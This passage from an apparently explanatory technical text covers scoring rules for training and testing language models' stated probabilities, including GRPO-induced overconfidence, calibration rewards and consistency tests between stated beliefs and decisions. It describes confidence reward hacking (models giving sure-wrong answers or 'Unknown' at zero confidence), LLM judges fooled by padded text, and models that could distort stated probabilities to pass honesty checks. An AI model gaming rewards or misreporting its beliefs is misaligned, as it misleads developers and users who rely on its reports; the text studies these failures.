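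Methods that use more than the system's answers also fall outside the theorem. Friedl and colleagues suggest using feedback from interpretability research, in which researchers try to infer a system's beliefs from its internal workings. Better instruments, such as a sunshine recorder in this example, would also help, but developers will probably never be able to observe everything they want to ask about. Peer prediction between two AI systems doesn't avoid the problem, because two simulators of the same evaluator would agree at least as reliably as two honest systems would.

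This problem also differs from the design of payoffs. A payoff gives a forecaster a reason to be honest when the answer will be rewarded, but developers want a system to stay honest after training, when its answers no longer earn any reward.

### Reporting facts and reporting probabilities

Friedl and colleagues' definition covers statements of fact, such as "the sun was shining". Language models usually answer questions with such statements. Suppose a system gives sunshine a probability of 40%, rain 35% and fog 25%. Its honest answer is then "sunshine", even though it gives that answer a 60% chance of being wrong. An honest system that gave sunshine a probability of 99% would answer the same way. If the question asked for probabilities instead, an honest system would report all three figures, and the definition would have to change.

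An honest answer in this sense is the mode of the system's belief, meaning the answer it considers most likely. If there are only a few possible answers, paying a dollar for a correct one would elicit the mode. But that payoff can't be used here, because no one can check which answer is correct.

Asking for probabilities doesn't remove that obstacle. Suppose the weather reporter thinks there is a 10% chance that the sun was shining but a 95% chance that the evaluator will say it was. If the developers apply a strictly proper score to the evaluator's verdict, the reporter maximizes its expected score by reporting 95%, its honest probability for the verdict, instead of 10%, its honest probability for sunshine. Developers can avoid this by training on questions whose outcomes they later observe. They can also compare a model's stated probabilities with its choices. Neither method guarantees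 honest answers to questions that nobody can check.

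## Training language models with scoring rules

If developers can observe outcomes later, they can use a proper score as a reward for training a language model. A human expert who knows the payoff compares the possible reports and chooses one. The same formula works differently in reinforcement learning, where a training program has the model produce several answers, scores them, and adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. This can work even if the model has no information about the payoff and no settled belief.

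In training, frequencies in the data take the place of a forecaster's belief. Suppose that 1,000 training questions look alike to a model, and the event happens in 700 of them. A forecast of 0.7 has the highest average quadratic score, so successful training leads the model to forecast 0.7. The score also rewards a model for making useful distinctions between questions. If the event happens 90% of the time in half of the questions and 50% of the time in the other half, a model that learns to tell the two kinds apart can raise its average score from −0.21 to −0.17.

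A proper score guarantees only that the right forecast gets the highest average reward. Whether training reaches that forecast depends on how the training program uses scores to adjust the model and when it stops.

### From a news event to an adjustment

To compare proper scores, Turtel and colleagues trained models on news events that had already happened. One question was whether the Trump administration would announce before March 1, 2026, that it was suspending or ending its 50% tariffs on Indian imports. The model received only articles published by January 15. A separate system, which did not see the model's forecast, determined the answer from later articles.

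For each question, the model generates eight separate chains of reasoning, each ending in a probability. The program scores each forecast against the outcome and subtracts the average of the eight scores from each score. It then makes the model more likely to produce the reasoning behind forecasts that scored above average and less likely to produce the reasoning behind those that scored below average.

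A single outcome can push the model in the wrong direction. If an event with a true probability of 70% happens, a forecast of 90% scores better than one of 70%. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that a forecast of 70% is calibrated only in aggregate, since about 30% of the events given that forecast should not happen. The adjustments favour 70% only when the program averages them over many questions.

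*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) introduced the method and used it to train Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters. Training reduced the model's quadratic loss by 27% and halved its calibration error, which is the average gap, across groups of similar forecasts, between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened. The trained model also outperformed a Qwen3 model seven times its size.

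### How an adjustment can break properness

Subtracting the group's average is harmless because it leaves the direction of the expected adjustment unchanged and, with eight forecasts, multiplies its size by 7/8. But Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular training method, also divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

Suppose the true probability is 0.7, and the model forecasts 0.7 half the time and 0.9 the other half. The table shows the results under the quadratic score.

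| | Event happens (70%) | Event does not happen (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for 0.7 | −0.09 | −0.49 | −0.21 |
| Score for 0.9 | −0.01 | −0.81 | −0.25 |
| Score for 0.9 minus group average | +0.04 | −0.16 | −0.02 |
| The same, divided by standard deviation | +1 | −1 | +0.4 |

Without the division, the average adjustment correctly makes a forecast of 0.9 less likely. That forecast scores slightly better than the others in its group when the event happens and much worse when it doesn't. The division makes the gain and the loss the same size, and because the event happens 70% of the time, the average adjustment then makes the exaggerated forecast more likely.

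Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, showed that this division causes overconfidence. They first trained a simple model to choose a probability from 1% to 99% for questions in 20 categories. With the division, the model learned to choose 1% for every category whose true probability was below 50% and 99% for every category above 50%. The linear payoff encourages almost the same forecasts. The calibration error was 0.239 with the division and 0.002 without it.

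They then trained Qwen3-4B on the logarithmic score to predict the results of gene-editing experiments. The calibration error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. Accuracy, counting any forecast above 50% as a "yes", was 67% with the division and 68% without it, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

The overconfidence reinforces itself. When the model's forecasts are spread evenly over the scale, the division does little harm. Once the forecasts drift above one half, their scores vary more when the event doesn't happen, so the division reduces the penalty for exaggerating by more than it reduces the reward.

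Ye and colleagues prove that, for any number of outcomes, the division has the same effect in large groups as changing the target. The new target is each outcome's true probability divided by the standard deviation of the scores under that outcome, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. In the example, 0.7/0.04 is 17.5 and 0.3/0.16 is 1.875, so the target becomes 17.5/19.375, or about 90%. With three or more outcomes, the new target can also be too cautious or favour the wrong outcome. In their experiments, the division made forecasts too extreme. It worsened both the quadratic and the logarithmic score, whichever served as the reward, without significantly changing how often the outcome with the highest forecast probability occurred.

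Many training programs also subtract a penalty for departing from the original model. The penalty is usually a weight β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' probabilities of producing each answer. The best trade-off gives each answer a probability proportional to

original probability × e^(expected score / β).

Suppose the original model outputs 0.9 nine times out of ten and 0.7 the rest of the time, and the true probability is again 70%. If β is 0.04, the best trade-off is to output 0.7 only 23% of the time, so longer training can't remove the error. If β is 0.01, the best trade-off is to output 0.7 86% of the time. Turtel and colleagues therefore used neither the division nor the penalty. A small enough penalty may do little damage, since Bereket and Leskovec's gene-editing models were well calibrated despite being trained with a penalty weight of 0.001.

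### Five proper scores compared

All strictly proper scores have the same best report, but training on different scores may still produce different forecasters when time and data are limited. To test this, Turtel and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B separately on each of five scores. They used 7,076 questions for training and 965 for testing, and kept the number of training steps and all other settings the same. The trained models made five forecasts for each test question.

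The last three columns of the table come from a statistical model that divides each improvement into parts due to bias, information and noise. Bias is a tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low overall. Information is variation in the forecasts that helps to predict outcomes, and noise is variation that doesn't. The figures are percentages of the original model's estimated quadratic loss, and positive numbers are improvements.

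| Reward | Quadratic score | Logarithmic score | Calibration error | Bias | Information | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | −0.186 | −0.559 | 0.110 | | | |
| Logarithmic | −0.165 | −0.513 | 0.043 | 6.1 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Quadratic | −0.165 | −0.519 | 0.057 | 5.8 | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| Spherical | −0.168 | −0.527 | 0.054 | 6.4 | 2.2 | −0.4 |
| Beta(2, 8) | −0.168 | −0.522 | 0.045 | 6.6 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
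| Beta(8, 8) | −0.173 | −0.554 | 0.095 | 3.7 | 3.7 | −1.6 |

Training with every reward improved the forecasts. About 28.5% of the test events happened, so a forecaster who always said 28.5% would have a quadratic score of −0.204. The original model beat this constant forecaster by 0.018, and the models trained on the logarithmic and quadratic scores beat the constant forecaster by 0.039. The improvement in quadratic score over the original model was significant at the 1% level for four of the rewards and at the 5% level for Beta(8, 8).

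Beta(8, 8) may have done worst because it puts very little weight on low probabilities, and most of the events in the data didn't happen. Its weight at 10% is less than a thousandth of its weight at 50%.

The logarithmic and quadratic rewards led to almost the same overall improvement, but the logarithmic reward reduced noise more and the quadratic reward added more information. Turtel and colleagues suggest that a noisy forecaster with little bias may suit someone who can average many forecasts, while someone who acts on a single forecast may prefer less noise. Even without any training, taking the median of the original model's five forecasts raised its quadratic score from −0.186 to −0.179, about a third of the gain from training on the quadratic score.

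Lower bias accounts for most of the improvement under the logarithmic, quadratic, spherical and Beta(2, 8) rewards. The trained models gave low probabilities much more often than the original model, which suggests that the original tended to overestimate how likely events were. A simple correction to its forecasts might remove some of that bias. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* recommends comparing proper-score training with such corrections, using the same data and computing budget for both.

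The main comparison used only one training run per reward, so chance may explain some of the differences. Turtel and colleagues repeated the training three times each for the logarithmic and quadratic rewards. The three quadratic runs scored between −0.168 and −0.164, a wider spread than that among the best four rewards in the table. On average, the logarithmic reward did slightly better even on the quadratic score, at −0.1651 against −0.1662. Its average calibration error was also lower, at 0.043 against 0.066. The two rewards still differed in information and noise.

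The amount of computing also differed between rewards. The model trained on Beta(8, 8) wrote about 2,700 tokens (words or parts of words) per forecast, seven times as many as the one trained on the spherical score. The experiment used only one original model and one set of yes/no questions about the news, so it doesn't show which score would work best with other models or questions.

### Learning to search as well as forecast

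Turtel and colleagues gave their models the relevant articles. Ye and colleagues trained the model GLM-4.5-Air to search for articles itself and to forecast each event on several dates before its outcome was known. Using several dates turned 1,028 events into 3,965 forecasting tasks. Training raised the quadratic score, added up over all possible outcomes, from −0.731 to −0.626 on one set of test questions and from −0.612 to −0.528 on another. Training on only one date per event gave smaller gains, raising the score on the first set only to −0.668.

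The gain could have come from better searches, better use of the evidence, or both. Ye and colleagues separated the two by having each model read the articles the other had found. When a model read the trained model's articles instead of the original model's, its score improved by 0.011 to 0.016. When the trained model read the same articles as the original, its score was better by about 0.06. Most of the gain in these tests therefore came from getting better at turning evidence into probabilities.

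### Answers with a stated confidence

For questions with a known answer, such as maths problems, developers often reward the model with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess then earns as much as a certain answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence q along with its answer, and used the reward

correct − (q − correct)²,

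where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is the payoff from the football example, so the model does best to give the answer most likely to be right and state its confidence honestly.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of those paragraphs. Rewarding correctness alone gave 63.0% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.37, while the combined reward gave 62.1% accuracy and an error of 0.03. On maths problems, the combined reward reduced the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10.

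The improvement carried over only partly to other subjects. On six other datasets, the original model had an average calibration error of 0.40. Training on correctness alone raised it to 0.46, and training on the combined reward lowered it to 0.21.

As with the football forecasts, the reward must include a point for correctness. Otherwise, the model maximizes its reward by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating zero confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on four datasets using the quadratic or logarithmic score alone, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. Models trained with rewards that allow this strategy sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

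One point for correctness may not be enough to favor the best available answer if the penalty for bad calibration is too large. Doubling the quadratic penalty makes a deliberately wrong answer the better choice whenever the best available answer has less than a 50% chance of being right. With the logarithmic score, the cutoff is about 65%. The table gives Tan and colleagues' results on questions similar to those Damani and colleagues used.

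| Reward | Accuracy, easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| Correctness and quadratic score | 63% | 42% | 20% |
| Correctness and twice the quadratic score | 53% | 23% | 10% |
| Correctness and logarithmic score | 20% | 6% | 2% |

The model lost the largest share of its correct answers on the hard questions, where giving up is most attractive.

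To see which rewards are safe, let f(c) be the reward for a right answer with confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward for honest confidence under a proper score is a convex function of p with slope f(p) − g(p). An answer that is more likely to be right therefore earns more if f is greater than g. Since f rises with confidence and g falls, it is enough to check that, at almost zero confidence, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one. The logarithmic reward fails this test because ln c falls without limit as c approaches zero, but it passes if developers give it a small enough weight and exclude extreme confidence levels.

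A reward that passes the test can still train a model poorly. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, most of the safe rewards kept accuracy close to the level achieved by rewarding correctness alone, but one reduced accuracy on the easy questions in a set of maths problems from 53% to 33%. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), which studies models that use tools, warns that the combined quadratic reward may make training unstable because a right answer with zero confidence earns 0, the same as a wrong answer with zero confidence. One of its remedies is to multiply the quadratic penalty by a third, so that every right answer earns at least 2/3 and no wrong answer earns more than 0.

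### Rewarding "I don't know"

To reward abstaining, a developer normally has to choose a confidence threshold. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids choosing a single threshold by averaging over all of them. For a threshold t, the earlier payoff was 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. Multiplying these by 2(1 − t) keeps the same threshold and gives 2(1 − t), 0 and −2t. A model that states confidence c answers at every threshold below c and abstains at the others. Adding up the rewards over all thresholds gives

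2c − c² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one,

which is Damani and colleagues' combined reward. The thresholds play the same role as the tickets at every price from which we built proper scores. Tan and colleagues prove that every reward that meets their conditions is a weighted sum of such threshold payoffs, plus fixed amounts for right and wrong answers, with at least as much for right ones.

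Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that tests which count only correct answers encourage guessing. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test of the same name that penalises wrong answers. It has 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, in areas such as law, health and software. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so answering raises a model's expected score only when the model is more than 50% confident. When the test came out in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a false answer than a correct one, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025).

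Leading models differed widely in the December 2026 results of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The test's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that aren't correct, including partial answers and refusals. It was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at maximum effort, had the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. These two figures imply that about 12% of its answers were wrong, a hallucination rate of roughly 57%.

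The model that guesses more can still have the higher net score if it also answers more questions correctly. If Claude Fable 5.2 had declined to answer only the questions it got wrong, its net score would have been 79 instead of 67. A model can also have a low hallucination rate without having much knowledge, by declining to answer whenever its confidence is low. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had the third-lowest rate, 8%.

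### Scores for written answers

Many useful answers are free-form text. For example, a developer may want to score a review of a scientific paper by comparing it with another review of the same paper. A review contains many claims, and the reviewer has no simple set of probabilities to report, so the usual definition of properness doesn't apply. In *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) instead require that rewriting a text without adding relevant information should not raise its expected score.

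A quantity called mutual information meets this requirement. It measures how much a text x reveals about a reference text y. One version is

½ × sum over all x and y of |P(x and y) − P(x) × P(y)|,

which is zero if the two texts are unrelated. For two yes/no answers, it equals twice the size of D, the measure in Kong's determinant mechanism. A theorem known as the data-processing inequality says that nobody can increase mutual information by changing x without learning anything more about y. Padding a review or making it sound more confident therefore can't help.

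The guarantee is weaker than strict properness because a reversible change can leave the mutual information the same. Like Kong's mechanism, the method can't detect a consistent swap, such as always writing "accept" for "reject" and vice versa.

Nobody can calculate the probabilities of all possible texts, so Xu and colleagues estimate mutual information with a language model. Their best method breaks the reference review into claims and asks the model which ones the new review supports. It then repeats this with a review of an unrelated paper in place of the reference review, and subtracts the second result from the first. General remarks such as "the experiments could be more extensive" tend to support claims in both reviews, so they add little to the score.

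The tests compared this method with language models that judged texts directly against a reference. They covered reviews, summaries and answers to questions from seven datasets. Some changes to the texts, such as adding empty sentences or exaggerating every claim, were attempts to raise the score without adding information. Others removed or distorted information and should have lowered the score.

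| Scoring method | Attempts that raised the score | Damaging changes that failed to lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Four language models as direct judges | 18 to 26 of 30 | 4 to 10 of 37 |
| Mutual information, whole texts | 0 of 30 | 15 of 37 |
| Mutual information, separate claims | 0 of 30 | 3 of 37 |

Twenty of the 30 attempts to fool Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded when it judged directly, but none did when it was used in the mutual-information methods. The model was the same, so the improvement came from the scoring method. The whole-text method was less sensitive to damage, and on two of the review datasets its score did not fall when the verdict was reversed.

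But direct judges agreed better with people. On the four datasets with human ratings, their correlations with those ratings ranged from 0.21 to 0.63, compared with 0.20 to 0.47 for the method based on separate claims. A developer who chose a score only for its agreement with human ratings would therefore probably choose one that is easy to manipulate.

The estimates also weaken the theoretical guarantee. If the estimated score is always within ε of the true mutual information, rewriting a text can raise its expected score by at most 2ε. But that error bound has to hold for every kind of rewriting, including kinds the language model handles badly. Xu and colleagues tested a fixed list of changes and did not train a model to maximise the score. Such training would favour the changes the estimate overvalues most, so they recommend tests in which an adversary searches for new ways to raise the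 score.

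## Whether language models act on the probabilities they state

A score used in training changes a model whether or not the model values it, but describing a score in a prompt only adds text to the model's input. Scores work on people because people want the money, but nobody knows what a language model wants, if anything, or whether a promised payment matters to it. If the model doesn't value the payment, every report is equally good to it, and the score gives it no reason to be honest.

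*Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025) had models bet a made-up currency called LLMCoin in a fictional prediction market on maths and logic questions. The experimenters acknowledge they did very little to convince the models that the currency mattered, which may have weakened any incentive. In a few runs, models bet more LLMCoin than they had.

Describing a payoff to a model can still change its answers. In Zhou and colleagues' web-search experiments, agents overstated their confidence when their instructions said they would be rewarded for being selected. But a model might respond to a payoff because it is following instructions or imitating a person, and in either case the probability it reports may not match the belief it would act on elsewhere.

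### Penalties described in a prompt

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) described the earlier payoff for "I don't know" to ten models, with penalties for a wrong answer ranging from 0.1 to 100 points. To maximize its expected score at the highest penalty, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% confident.

Raising the penalty for wrong answers barely changed how often the models abstained or their stated confidence. With penalties of 10 or more on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, the models' decisions matched the best policy for their stated confidence only 12% to 62% of the time. GPT-5-nano's confidence averaged 51%, far too low to justify answering, but its decisions matched the best policy only 19% of the time. If a program had applied the correct threshold for each penalty to GPT-5-nano's stated confidence, its rescaled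 score would have risen from −0.69 to almost zero. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, seem to have reached the opposite conclusion. They offered models programming contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. Each model estimated its chance of success, then accepted or declined. All the models were overconfident, but their decisions were approximately rational given their estimates.

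The two results conflict less than they seem to. A $1 loss corresponds to a penalty of 1, which is within the range, up to 5, where Wang and colleagues also found that decisions mostly matched the best policy. At low penalties, an overconfident model can follow the best policy just by answering nearly everything. Barkan and colleagues also estimated each model's attitude to risk from its choices, while Wang and colleagues required models to maximise the stated points.

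### Comparing a probability with a decision

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) use a model's decisions, rather than payoffs, to test the probabilities it states. They ask the model for a probability and, in a separate conversation, for a decision about the same case. They then test whether the stated probability could be the belief behind the decision.

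If a model acts on the probability it states, that probability should reflect everything the model knows about the case that affects its decision. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease, and 30 of them have it. In separate conversations, it diagnoses the disease in 40 of the 100. Of those 40, 18 (45%) have it, compared with 12 (20%) of the other 60, so the model's decisions must use information that the stated 30% leaves out.

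A model can pass the test even if its stated probability is inaccurate. If 50 of the 100 patients were ill, the model would pass as long as half of those it diagnosed and half of the others were ill.

This test doesn't require knowing the model's utility function. A model that puts great weight on missed illnesses will diagnose at lower probabilities than one that puts great weight on false alarms. But if two patients have the same probability of being ill, each decision has the same expected utility for both, whatever the model's priorities or aversion to risk. The model may still choose differently by chance, but those differences would be unrelated to who is ill.

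The test assumes that the model's preferences depend only on its decision and whether the patient is ill. A model that disliked diagnosing young people could fail the test if it also underestimated how much the risk rises with age. Yamin and colleagues count such a preference as part of the model's belief, because its decisions can't reveal the difference.

A model that stated random probabilities and made random decisions would pass this first test. The second test therefore checks whether choices shift consistently as the stated probability rises. If the only options are "ill" and "well", the share of "ill" diagnoses should never fall. With a third option, such as declining to diagnose, the right direction is less obvious. Let d(a) be how much more option a is worth when the patient is ill than when the patient is well. At probability p, the expected utility of option a is

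utility if the patient is well + p × d(a),

so a higher p favours options with a higher d. The average of d over the model's choices should therefore rise with p. Since nobody knows the model's values of d, Yamin and colleagues search for any values that would make this average rise across five groups of cases, ordered by stated probability. A model clearly violates the condition only if the average falls somewhere for every possible set of values.

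They prove that a model passes both tests exactly when its behaviour matches that of some near-rational decision maker who really holds the stated probabilities. "Near-rational" allows for some randomness in the choices.

### Results on medical cases

Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 at minimal and high reasoning effort, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four diagnostic tasks. Two tasks used records of heart disease and diabetes, and the other two used probability models of fever and crying in children, built by a paediatric expert. The researchers drew 200 cases for each task and repeated the questions five times. The language models could diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide.

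All 16 combinations of task and model setting failed the first test. To see how much information the probabilities left out, Yamin and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict who was ill from the stated probability, then added the decision as a second input. The table shows how much the second input reduced the squared error, averaged over the four tasks, and how many tasks had strictly consistent choices in the second test.

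| Model setting | Error reduction from adding the decision | Tasks with strictly consistent choices |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 2 of 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 3 of 4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 2 of 4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 2 of 4 |

The reduction was clearly above zero in only half of the 16 combinations, so some of the failures had little practical importance. It was largest for Llama on diabetes, at about 30%. Recalibrating the stated probabilities to match how often patients were ill did not fix the failures.

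In the second test, nine combinations showed strictly consistent choices, and another six were compatible with choices that never shifted in the wrong direction. Only Llama on the fever task clearly violated the condition.

Yamin and colleagues also told the models that squared error would determine their score. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek, this changed the stated probabilities by 7 to 11 percentage points, about as much as they varied when the ordinary question was repeated. Llama's changed by 22 points, compared with 10 when the ordinary question was repeated. Llama's answers therefore depended heavily on the wording, but the change doesn't show whether they became more honest.

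The ordinary variation also matters for the first test. A model can fail that test without concealing anything if its decisions come from a steady belief and its stated probability is a noisy version of that belief, because the decisions will then contain information that the probability lacks.

A model can also pass both tests without being honest, for example by halving every probability before stating it. The halved figure contains the same information and rises whenever the real one does. If the model diagnoses an illness whenever the real probability exceeds 50%, it looks like an honest model that diagnoses above 25% because it puts great weight on avoiding missed illnesses. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could pass. Passing also provides no evidence about cases unlike the ones tested.

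### Choices with stated stakes

Stating the stakes can expose a model that halves its probabilities, if the model accepts those stakes and doesn't adjust its choices to hide the distortion. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked nine models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas. The models judged whether patients had kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was the werewolf, and which condition in a social science experiment would produce the higher result.

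Twelve of the questions asked for a decision and described the stakes in one of three ways. For example, a model should make the same choice whether it is told to act above a probability of 20%, told that a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm, or told that acting is a bet that wins four points or loses one.

Smolin and Wilder treat every answer as a noisy measurement of one hidden number, the model's degree of belief. They estimate this number from some answers and use it to predict the others. For the most capable models, these predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. Allowing two hidden numbers didn't detectably improve the predictions. For the best models, a single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

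GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models examined in detail, also came closest to switching its choices at the stated threshold, and the description of the stakes made little difference. Weaker models often acted only at a higher probability when the choice took the form of a bet.

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, found much less agreement between stated probabilities and bets in older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for probabilities on open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, then had the models bet at the market's odds. No model bet in the direction implied by its stated probabilities more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models often bet the other way on most questions. Most of the models could bet correctly on simple cases such as a fair coin. However, the prompt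 stressed that the market was fair, and a model that took this to mean the market's probability was correct would have had no reason to prefer either side.

Studies may disagree partly because they treat a model as if it had one fixed belief. Smolin and Wilder had two models write several lines of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each. Differences between the lines of reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. Yamin and colleagues obtained the probability and the decision in separate conversations, so different reasoning may explain some of the failures in their first test.

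Evidence also suggests that a model's confidence helps cause its decisions. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) measured models' confidence in their answers before giving them the option to abstain. Stated confidence predicted later abstention in all four models they analysed. The researchers then altered the internal activity of one model, Gemma 3 27B. Raising its confidence made it abstain less often, and lowering it had the opposite effect.

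A model's stated confidence may predict its choices without being its best estimate of the truth. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) finds that stated confidence is more closely related to whether a model will stand by its answer than to whether the answer is right. After recalibration, the probabilities the model assigned to the words of its answer were a better guide to correctness than its stated confidence.

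Yamin and colleagues, Smolin and Wilder, and Kumaran and colleagues all find that stated probabilities help to predict models' choices. The first two teams find the closest match between probabilities and choices in the strongest models they tested. The evidence is less consistent on whether models adjust their choices correctly when the stakes change. The models Wang and colleagues tested mostly didn't, while GPT-5.6 Terra came close.

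### Probabilities that contradict each other

A model's stated probabilities may also be inconsistent with one another. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measures this inconsistency by treating the probabilities as prices for bets. In one example, a model gave a 40% chance that a stock's next daily return would be slightly negative, a 38.33% chance that it would be slightly positive, and an 81.67% chance that it would be one or the other. Someone could buy $1 bets on the first two events for a total of 78.33 cents and sell a $1 bet on the third for 81.67 cents. The payouts cancel whatever happens, so this set of bets, called a Dutch book, guarantees a profit of 3.34 cents.

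Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models about 14 related events for each of 100 combinations of stock and date, putting each question in a separate conversation. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar staked against GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents against Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied much less, with average quadratic scores between −0.216 and −0.197, though the more coherent models also tended to be more accurate.

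Irrelevant remarks made GPT-OSS-120B less coherent. Even "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" had a significant effect, and the most disruptive remarks increased the guaranteed profit about tenfold. Random variation wasn't the main cause of its incoherence, because 95% of its answers were identical in all five repetitions. Asking about all 14 events at once almost eliminated the problem.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) similarly reports that probabilities from different conversations often broke the rules of probability, but that stronger models were mostly coherent within a single dialogue. This may partly be because a model that has its earlier answers in context can make later ones consistent with them.

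A model that acts consistently on its stated probabilities doesn't necessarily state coherent ones. Yamin and colleagues checked whether the risk a model stated for a patient equalled the average of the risks it stated for each possible value of one additional fact, weighted by the probability it gave each value. The models' errors were usually much larger than those of a simple statistical model, and the models that did well on the decision tests didn't necessarily do well on this one. Pal and colleagues found that models also revised their probabilities poorly. All but one predicted diabetes less accurately after seeing more of a patient's measurements.

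A coherence check needs no outcomes, so developers can use it even on questions whose answers nobody can verify. But it can't show that the probabilities are accurate or honest. As Andrews and Sarkar point out, a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is coherent. A model is also coherent if it always reports what a coherent evaluator would believe instead of what it believes itself.
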